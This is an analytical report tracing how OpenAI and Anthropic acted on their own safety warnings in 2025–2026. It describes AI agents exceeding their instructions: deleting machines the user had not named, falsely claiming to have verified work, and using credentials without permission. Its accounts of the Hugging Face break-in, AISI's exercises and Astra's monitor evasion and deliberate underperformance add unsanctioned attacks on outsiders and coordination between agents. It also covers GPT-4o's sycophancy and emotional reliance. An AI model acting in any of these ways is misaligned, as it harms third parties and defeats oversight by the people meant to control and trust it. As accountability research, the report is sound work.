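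OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it seems not to have done so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical using almost exactly the 2025 definition, without mentioning a new version of the framework.

### Were the safeguards for Astra enough?

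OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also accepted safeguards that might interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI published figures to support the release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs when OpenAI left its production safeguards off, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own tests, but they compare two models on the same tasks.

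Another result in the overview is harder to reconcile with the framework. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded monitoring during sabotage tasks. If a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the framework asks for a safety argument that holds up despite that ability. OpenAI responds that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security rules. This could be enough, because the framework's illustrative standards let a lab rely on good alignment instead of monitoring, but relying on alignment makes the alignment tests much more important. OpenAI says it is still investigating the implications for monitoring.

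By September, OpenAI had the kind of safeguard that was missing in February. Its monitors could stop an action instead of reviewing it afterwards, and they covered all tool use in Astra's external deployment as well as internal work. This is a recorded action on the concern OpenAI had deferred, though it came seven months and several models later.

The closest thing to a full halt came after Astra's release. On 20 September a model in training got round OpenAI's network restrictions. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It did so because of the security incident, not because a model had reached a capability threshold.

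### When labs admit a lapse

Labs occasionally report their own failures to follow a framework. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and said it had sometimes failed to meet the policy's exact requirements. For example, it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to its provisional tests. It also thought that standard techniques might have slightly improved its models' performance in some evaluations. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

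This was useful because outsiders would have struggled to discover a three-day delay. Anthropic concluded that it needed to track compliance better and that the policy needed more flexibility. The new version lengthened the regular interval for evaluations from three months to six. Longer intervals may allow better tests, but they also make it easier to comply, so a later year without missed deadlines wouldn't by itself show that Anthropic had become more careful.

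OpenAI made a more consequential admission on 18 August 2026, when it said it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It said it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. OpenAI described this as a gap in its approach, not a breach of its framework. The framework's wording allows that reading, since the rule on misalignment covers "large-scale internal deployment" and a cybersecurity test may not count as one.

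OpenAI promises in the framework to investigate possible violations and take corrective action. It doesn't promise to publish the findings, so the public can't tell whether it has ever upheld a complaint.

### Who decides what a rule means?

In several of these disputes, the lab said the rule didn't apply to the model. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. Google said Deep Think ran on a model it had already evaluated.

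xAI did the same with an unusually precise rule. In August 2025 it set a limit on how often a model could lie in a test called MASK, and said it wouldn't deploy a model that did so more than half the time. Gallagher reports that a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. A precise number is easy to check, but it doesn't help much if the lab can decide afterwards which models it covers.

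Some of these exceptions may be justified, since no framework can anticipate every product and the people who wrote a rule may well know what they meant by it. Labs also sometimes interpret their rules strictly, as OpenAI did when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence. But a lab often has to interpret a rule just before a launch, when a strict reading would be most disruptive. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

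Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model, and the company's leadership appoints the group's members. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle a dispute over coverage before a release. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but nobody applies a similar principle to safety frameworks at that point. A dated internal document showing that OpenAI had always meant to include the autonomy condition would strengthen its case considerably, but it hasn't published one.

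OpenAI has since proposed rules that would also apply to its competitors. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses a defined capability threshold. They don't say who would enforce this. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But the figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

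## What followed the warnings about agents exceeding their instructions?

Thresholds such as High and Critical depend mainly on what a model can do. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also documented a concern that their models tended to take actions nobody had asked for. That summer, both labs' models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. An outsider can therefore trace this concern from the warning to the harm and then the response.

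The tracing method requires a written standard for what counts as a response. A reasonable standard here is a change to the model or its supervision, followed by a test, preferably run by someone else, showing that the next model exceeds its instructions less often. This standard was written in hindsight, so it is weaker than one that a coder set in June.

### OpenAI's warning

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (26 June 2026) includes this concern in the first of the five points that the company considered most important. To measure it, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final turn of its employees' past coding sessions, while another model simulated the responses of their tools. An automated monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data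 without asking. Level 4 is an action that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had never seen Sol take one.

Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real use by its staff. OpenAI gave three examples. In one, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it deleted three others without asking, and work may have been lost. In another, Sol wrote in a research draft that it had verified an equation when it hadn't. In the third, it used stored login credentials without the user's authorisation.

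OpenAI attributed the behaviour to overeagerness and to the model's tendency to treat anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. It suspected that part of the cause was Sol's greater persistence at its highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI's staff commonly use. It advised users to supervise the model's work, especially on long tasks, and said that reducing the behaviour was a major focus of its research for future models.

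The full card, published on 9 July, also reports a decline on a related test, which measured how often OpenAI's models avoided overwriting a user's changes while working on the same files. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and Sol 0.83, so the failure rate rose from 12% to 17%. OpenAI described Sol's score as slightly lower, and the test is deliberately difficult. OpenAI had added cautious instructions for earlier models to prevent such accidents, but relied on training instead for GPT-5.6.

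The section on coding agents has the same findings, three examples and promise of research in both cards. The most visible addition in the July card is about misuse by people. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI had given the preview to a small group of partners at the US government's request and said it would keep testing during that period. It then made the models generally available without reporting any new result or measure on overstepping. In July the concern would have counted as "deferred".

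### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, starting two days after the full card came out. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model involved, so it did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The agents, which ran on Sol and the unreleased model, were working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark that tests hacking skills. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published reports on the incident. METR found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, not to steal the answers.

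This looks much like the behaviour in the card, but on a far larger scale. The agents kept working on a hard task and treated systems outside it as available to them. However, the card described single agents working for a user, and it gave readers no reason to expect hundreds of agents to coordinate.

Another case came to light on 4 August. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had run one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, two by Sol and 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

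OpenAI replied that the instructions had named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. It also pointed out that AISI had turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking, and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. These facts matter for estimating the risk to ordinary users, but they are less reassuring about tests, because testers often turn classifiers off to find out what a model can do. OpenAI disclosed another case the same day, found by the security firm Irregular, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

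### What OpenAI changed

| Date in 2026 | Event | Role in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | OpenAI reports in the preview card that Sol oversteps more often than GPT-5.5 | Concern |
| 9 July | OpenAI repeats the finding in the full card | Concern, with a promise of research |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Harm |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and admits gaps in monitoring | Action |
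| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their reports | Investigation |
| 3 September | OpenAI reports fewer serious flags for GPT-6 Astra | Re-test by the lab |
| 20 September | A model in training gets round network restrictions | Unplanned test of the new controls |
| 28 September | AISI reports more out-of-scope attacks by Astra than by Sol | Re-test by an outsider |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra, having recently resumed training without internet access | Further action |

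OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the new internal controls. OpenAI tightened the rules for training and evaluation after the Hugging Face attack, and again when it realised that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Its monitoring of Astra now extends to tests and training runs, and alerts staff who can stop the work.

The company also introduced alignment tests that a model has to pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted use. This may be the most relevant change, because the tests can hold a model back before employees start using it. The GPT-5.6 cards came out after employees had already been using Sol.

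OpenAI itself links the controls to the attack, so that connection is unusually clear. The evidence that the June warning led to them is much weaker. OpenAI had the finding before the attack but announced the controls only afterwards, so the attack is the more likely cause.

### Did the next model overstep less?

OpenAI reported that when it repeated the simulation on 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 or above, compared with 73 times for Sol, a reduction of 53%. If the tasks are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

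Two other tests in OpenAI's card support the same conclusion. One measured how often the model looked for a way around a warning or refusal while doing office work. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The other measured how often the model tried to get past a block after a second model had stopped an action as unsafe. Sol did so 5% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI built both tests after it had finished training Astra, so it can't have trained Astra to pass them. That makes these results stronger evidence than a better score on an old test would be, though 19% is still high.

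The three examples on the GPT-5.6 cards make a more specific check possible.

| Sol's behaviour in the July card | Result for Astra in September | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed machines the user hadn't named | Destructive actions in workplace tests fell from 2.9% to 0% | Acted and re-tested |
| Claimed work it hadn't done | Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra | Acted and re-tested |
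| Used credentials without permission | The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials | Acted, by the lab's word only |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because neither model took any destructive action in these tests when given the default instructions, which tell the model when to ask for approval. OpenAI had made general changes to training, but the published figures don't show that the problem with credentials improved. One of Astra's serious flags was for taking a service's credential and using it without asking, which closely resembles Sol's behaviour in the July card.

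The comparison also uses Sol as its baseline, and OpenAI had already reported that Sol was worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI left GPT-5.5 out of the September simulation and raised the number of misbehaviour categories it tracks from six to eleven, so readers can't combine the two cards to find out whether Astra has returned to GPT-5.5's level.

Some of the drop in flags could also come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour. The monitor relies partly on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while working, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious lapses but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. The catch rate seems unlikely to have fallen that far for destructive actions, which OpenAI says are usually visible without the reasoning, but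 such a fall is more plausible for subtle deception.

Astra's output also referred to a possible test more often than Sol's, in 9.6% of the simulated tasks compared with 2.8%. To check whether this explained why Astra had fewer serious flags, OpenAI left out every task in which either model's output contained such a reference, and Astra still had 57% fewer than Sol. This check misses cases where a model recognises a test without writing that down. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage over three days, did not consider low rates of misbehaviour in its tests substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra so often recognised them as tests.

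### Why the UK institute found the opposite

Before Astra's release, AISI tested it in a simulation of a difficult hacking exercise. The model had already failed several times, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting harmful code in software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets, all simulated, were outside the exercise.

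OpenAI's card gives a lower figure for Astra, 12% (60 of 499 runs), and doesn't include a comparison with Sol. AISI was still running follow-up experiments at that point, which presumably explains the difference.

AISI's result and OpenAI's can both be right because they measure different situations. Most of OpenAI's simulated tasks were ordinary software work. AISI chose a situation in which models had gone wrong before. A new model can be more careful in the first and more dangerous in the second, and its overall record then depends on how often it meets each. If $w$ is the share of tasks that resemble AISI's exercise, the overall rate is

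$$(1-w)\,r_{\text{coding}} + w\,r_{\text{hacking}}$$

For Astra the two rates are 0.063% and 29.2%, and for Sol they are 0.135% and 6.3%. The totals are equal when $w$ is about 0.3%, or one task in 320. Astra oversteps less often than Sol overall if such tasks are rarer than that, and more often if they are more common. This comparison counts a serious flag in a coding session the same as a completed attack. The attack is much worse, so Astra probably becomes the riskier model at a lower $w$.

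Labs and their testers routinely ask models to solve near-impossible hacking problems with the classifiers off, which is how the Hugging Face attack began. Very few ordinary customers do this, so OpenAI's figure is the better guide to Astra's behaviour for most users, while AISI's is the better guide to the risk inside a lab.

Skill may explain part of the gap, because AISI's percentage counts completed attacks and a weaker model can try one and fail. But skill can't easily explain the whole gap, since AISI also saw Astra take a range of other unsanctioned actions more often than the older models did.

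Astra often asked for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. This resembles the permissive reading of instructions that OpenAI described in June. When AISI changed the task wording to rule out the internet more explicitly, the count in OpenAI's card fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. Clear instructions are evidently a good safeguard, but only if whoever writes them foresees what to rule out.

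AISI thinks the main weakness of its test is that Astra may have realized it was in a simulation. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were real, and the result would be much less worrying if it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that they weren't. AISI responds that models from another lab had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before going out of scope. A model that behaves well only when it thinks the targets are real is still dangerous if it sometimes mistakes real targets for simulated ones.

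To its credit, OpenAI published AISI's early findings in its own card. Socket, a software security company, complains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left those findings out. In the announcement, OpenAI said that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never had. A customer who read only the announcement would not have known that an outside tester had seen Astra go beyond its authorised target.

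The June concern counts as acted on and re-tested for coding work, based on the lab's own figures, but not for hacking exercises, because the only outside comparison there shows the rate rising with each of the last three models. If the whole concern had a single row, that row would have to take the weaker code.

### The incident on 20 September

On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's new monitoring alerted staff, but the automatic mechanism for stopping the model failed, so OpenAI had to stop the run manually.

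This is a clear improvement on July. OpenAI detected the problem itself instead of learning about an attack from the victim, and the consequences seem to have been far smaller. But the network restrictions and the automatic stop both failed, so OpenAI had to rely on staff to respond to the alert. That may be adequate for one training run, but it would be harder with hundreds of agents acting at once.

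OpenAI then paused training and other work with tools for its most capable models, but it isn't clear exactly how long the pause lasted. IT之家 reported 11 days, while Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported on 17 November that OpenAI had "only recently resumed". Both could be accurate if OpenAI restarted different kinds of work at different times. Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI cut off the models' internet access before resuming training.

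Cutting off access is a more reliable safeguard than asking a model to stay within its task, if the isolation holds. But it doesn't make the model more careful, and customers will still want agents that can use the internet.

Another case became public that month, when Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government site for Medicare statistics and accessed files that weren't public. Help Net Security reported the week of his statement but not the date of the break-in. If it happened before August, it is another example of the failures that the new controls were meant to prevent, but a later date would make it evidence that they didn't work.

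### Anthropic's warning and what came after it

Anthropic had documented a similar concern earlier, when it reported reckless actions by Claude Mythos Preview during testing in the model's 7 April card.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Role in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version of Mythos Preview | Internal use |
| 7 April | Anthropic records reckless actions in the card | Concern |
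| From April | Claude models get into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests | Harm |
| July | Mythos 5 takes 17 unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise | Harm, at an outside tester |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses the three breaches | Disclosure |
| 4 August | AISI discloses its own incident | Disclosure |
| 31 August | Anthropic lists changes to its testing and training | Action |
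| 23 October | AISI publishes an investigation of why Mythos 5 acted as it did | Outside investigation |

The three breaches involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a model that Anthropic used only internally. Anthropic attributed them to a configuration error that left a testing environment run by another company connected to the open internet. The error suggests a different fault from the recklessness described on the card, which means going ahead despite having reason to know better, or without checking. A model that attacks a real company because it has good reason to think the company is part of the exercise has made a mistake about its surroundings.

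AISI's exercise helps separate the two explanations, because AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and named the networks the agents were allowed to attack. Mythos 5 still targeted people and projects outside those networks, so bad configuration can't fully explain this model's behaviour, although it may be enough to explain some of the three breaches.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times across several models, so judging whether Mythos 5, with 17 actions, was more reckless than Sol, with two, would require the number of runs for each. The actions also weren't independent. Researchers told Axios that all 19 came from "a few connected behaviors".

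In its post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Halting the evaluations directly addresses the breaches, because it removes the tests in which a model could attack outsiders. It does little about the concern on the card, since it doesn't change the model's tendencies, and Anthropic lost a source of information about those tendencies during the halt.

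The pause in training addresses the card's concern more directly. Models pick up habits during reinforcement learning, and an environment that rewards finishing a task no matter how it is done could plausibly teach recklessness. But a pause helps only if the lab changes the environments before training resumes. A later model's results on the tests in which Mythos Preview acted recklessly would settle whether the pause helped.

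The breaches and the recklessness belong in separate rows, both rated "acted, by the lab's word only". The evidence on the breaches could improve fairly easily, for example if the company that ran the testing environment confirmed that the environment is now isolated.

AISI had the same problem as the labs. On 21 July it reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and two weeks later it disclosed that agents in one of its own exercises had targeted real people. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. On 1 October it published an update on changes to its evaluation security and the work that remained.

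### Later models, to December 2026

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it had trouble staying within its authority, and went on to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In the new card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the two GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This is close to the second of Sol's three faults, so the progress on honesty that OpenAI reported in September may have partly reversed.

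GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. That conclusion seems too strong, since similar scores could also mean that nothing changed. But greater awareness of tests makes a similar score weaker evidence than it was for the previous model.

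Meanwhile, one lapse could now do more harm. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol had failed every time. But according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models' safeguards were off, no security staff were defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models were also attacking the target they had been given, so the test didn't measure whether they stay within scope. Still, if a newer model oversteps half as often but succeeds far more often when it does, the total risk may have gone up.

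### Could the warnings have prompted action in time?

Someone outside OpenAI who read the preview card on 26 June had 15 days before the attack on Hugging Face, but could not make OpenAI act. It is more useful to ask whether OpenAI's own staff had enough information to act on.

OpenAI had a good deal of warning. By the time of the preview card, it had seen agents exceed their instructions more often, both in simulation and in real internal use. If Transformer's estimate is right, the long-horizon model had published its results on GitHub against instructions by about the middle of May. OpenAI also wrote in the card that its findings were most useful as a signal about the risk of internal deployment, which was the right risk to examine. It told customers to supervise the model on long tasks, but it was not monitoring all of its own tests.

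The first point in the card contained the two facts that mattered most in July: GPT-5.6 had become much better at hacking, and it was more likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI treated the improved hacking ability as a reason for safeguards against misuse by customers. Together, the two facts were also a reason to watch the model closely during hacking tests.

However, OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 couldn't complete an attack on a hardened target by itself, and it had never seen Sol act on a broader misaligned plan. Staff who relied on these findings could reasonably have expected small accidents in colleagues' projects. A more capable model without a card was also involved in July, and a warning about Sol understated the danger from that model.

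The low absolute rate was probably also falsely reassuring. In the September simulation, the monitor flagged Sol for serious misbehaviour in 0.135% of tasks. At that rate, 1,200 independent tasks would produce 1.6 serious flags on average, with an 80% chance of at least one. The Hugging Face agents exchanged messages, so they weren't independent, and their tasks were far more likely to provoke overstepping. In OpenAI's later test based on the break-in, with production safeguards off, Sol attacked systems outside the task in more than half of runs.

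OpenAI could have responded in June by extending its monitoring, since it did so within weeks of the attack, although this took substantial computing power. The attack lasted until 13 July, so an alert on the first day would have given staff a chance to limit it. The failure on 20 September shows that they would also have needed a reliable way to stop the agents.

Anthropic had less time between its warning and the harm. Its card came out on 7 April, and the tests that led to the breaches date back to the same month, so the first breach may already have happened. Checking that every testing environment was isolated could still have prevented any later breaches. The reckless behaviour described in the card was a good reason to check, even if nobody at Anthropic suspected a configuration error.

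## What happened to the concern about emotional reliance on GPT-4o?

OpenAI's concern that people might become emotionally reliant on ChatGPT has a two-year history, whereas the warnings about overstepping agents came only days or weeks before the harm. The concern also involves ordinary users rather than agents in a test. Much of its history falls between major releases, so someone who only compared successive system cards would miss it.

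### What OpenAI recorded in 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, in May 2024, at first with text output only. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published on 8 August, focuses on the model's voice. In a short passage on emotional reliance, OpenAI reports that some early testers seemed to be forming a connection with the model, including one who told it, "This is our last day together."

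OpenAI thought these instances looked benign but wanted to know what would happen over longer periods. It suggested that people who socialised with the model might need less human contact, which could help lonely people but might harm healthy relationships. It also thought users might come to depend on a model that remembers details about them.

OpenAI said it intended to "further study the potential for emotional reliance", including the role of voice. It gave no deadline, measure or safeguard. It was much more specific about the risk of the model imitating someone's voice without permission, for which it had built a classifier and published the results. Emotional reliance also fell outside the four categories that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework then covered, so the framework set no threshold at which OpenAI would have to respond.

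Emotional reliance is a borderline entry for a table of concerns because OpenAI called the examples benign. But OpenAI also called reliance a "risk area" that needed investigation, which is enough to include it. The outcome code for August 2024 is "deferred".

### The studies with MIT

OpenAI carried out the promised research with the MIT Media Lab and published two papers in spring 2025. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 981 people used GPT-4o for 28 days. The researchers asked participants to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, impersonal or open-ended).

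People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The regression coefficient was largest for dependence, at 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. For the same amount of use, people who used voice fared better than those who used text, although OpenAI had worried most about voice. That advantage faded among heavy users.

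The trial can't show that heavy use caused the dependence, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the time people spent. People who were becoming lonelier might have talked to the chatbot more as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to ChatGPT for hours.

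The other study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), covers heavier use. It used automated classifiers on more than three million conversations and a survey that received 4,076 replies. It compared a random sample of voice mode users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 users of voice mode on at least one day. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority in either group saw it as a friend.

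The trial paper is dated 25 March 2025, 229 days after the card. OpenAI had kept its promise, and the finding about heavy users gave it a reason to act. But a study doesn't reduce a risk by itself, so the concern remained "deferred".

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A month later, on 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among the resulting safety concerns.

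OpenAI had combined several changes to the model's training that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The update generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of questions, including those about behaviour. People also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which compare versions of a model among a small share of users. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

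Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out each model by hand, said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite this vague warning because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI responded quickly. The code for the sycophancy is "acted, by the lab's word only" because OpenAI's account contains no before-and-after measurement.

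Emotional reliance needs its own row because OpenAI could fix the model's flattery without reducing users' attachment to it. In its 2 May account, published almost nine months after the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that its research projects on emotional reliance "haven't yet become part of the deployment process". A reliance test might not have stopped the April update, since a model can flatter people without encouraging them to give up their friends.

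OpenAI promised several changes to how it releases models:

- It would treat problems such as deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.
- It would add tests for sycophancy.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

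The last promise matters for tracing what OpenAI did about a risk, because OpenAI describes its safety testing in system cards only for "big new launches". It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, and it didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

### The measures of October 2025

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* claimed that GPT-5 had brought "meaningful improvements" in avoiding unhealthy reliance, but admitted that the company's safeguards could fall short in long conversations. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, also from OpenAI, announced a plan to send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which would follow safety guidelines more consistently.

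OpenAI updated the default model on 3 October and published the results on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company said it had begun rerouting sensitive conversations and would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. It estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues reported that ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, and 0.15% of that would be more than 600,000 people.

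OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways.

| Evidence | Comparison | Result for emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | Default model before and after the update | About 80% fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines |
| Automated test on difficult conversations | GPT-5 in August and October | Acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% |
| Ratings by clinicians | GPT-4o and the October GPT-5 | 42% fewer undesired replies |

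The exact scores in the second row come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). They look like a near-complete fix, with failures falling by 95%. The clinicians' ratings are less encouraging, because a 42% reduction leaves more than half of GPT-4o's undesired replies. The two results don't contradict each other, since they have different baselines and probably different conversations. However, only the clinicians made a direct comparison with GPT-4o, the model in the original concern, and they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

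OpenAI built the automated test around cases that its existing models handled badly. A different model would probably have scored higher on those cases even if it were no better overall. OpenAI also used the same detailed guidelines to train the model and to define a good reply, so a high score shows that the model learned the guidelines but doesn't measure whether following them makes people less dependent.

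The August claim about GPT-5 is hard to check. OpenAI created the automated test later and then ran it on the August model, which scored 50.7% on deliberately difficult cases. That could be an improvement over GPT-4o, but OpenAI published no GPT-4o score on that test.

### Do the 2026 cards report the test consistently?

OpenAI did make the test routine. It says in the GPT-5.1 card that its safety review before deployment now includes emotional reliance. The subject appears again in 2026, though its format and place in the card vary. OpenAI put simulated conversations about mental health under "Health" in the GPT-5.5 card, then moved them to "Safety" in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published on 4 May.

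OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the August update to ChatGPT, is more useful because it reports six models' scores on the same test. In the test, another model simulates a difficult user over a long conversation, and the score is the share of the tested model's replies that comply with OpenAI's policies.

| Model | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% | 81.6% |
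| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 96.5% | 91.1% |

Readers can't compare these scores with the 97.6% from October 2025. OpenAI's standard tests judge only the last reply in a fixed conversation, whereas this one judges every reply in a conversation that changes as it goes on. The newer method is better suited to reliance, which develops over time, but it makes a high percentage easier to misread. Suppose a conversation contains 20 replies and each has an independent 96.1% chance of complying. The chance that all 20 comply is

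$$0.961^{20} \approx 0.45$$

More than half of such conversations would then contain at least one violation. At the June model's 98.9%, about a fifth would. Violations probably cluster in particular conversations, which would lower both figures, and the simulated users are much harder to handle than real ones. OpenAI doesn't consider the drop in the reliance score between June and August statistically significant.

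OpenAI considers the drop on self-harm significant, but it released Sol anyway. It said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies on self-harm, mental health or reliance in online experiments, and that it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. OpenAI made a similar choice in April 2025, and had since promised to block launches over warning signs even when A/B tests looked good. But the online evidence was more relevant this time, because OpenAI counted bad replies as well as asking whether people liked the model. Sol also scored higher on self-harm than the version from May. The release was therefore easier to defend than the one in 2025, though OpenAI didn't publish the online figures.

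The August card also has OpenAI's first separate scores for users under 18. Sol scored 92.1% on reliance and the June model scored 93.7%, a difference OpenAI again found insignificant. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol on the under-18 reliance test.

### Are people less reliant on ChatGPT?

All these tests measure what the model writes. thezvi objects that OpenAI's mental health scores for GPT-5.5 only record whether the model broke a policy, when the more important question is whether the reply helps or harms the user. This objection is especially strong for reliance, because a model could tell a user to see their friends in every conversation and the user could still talk to no one else.

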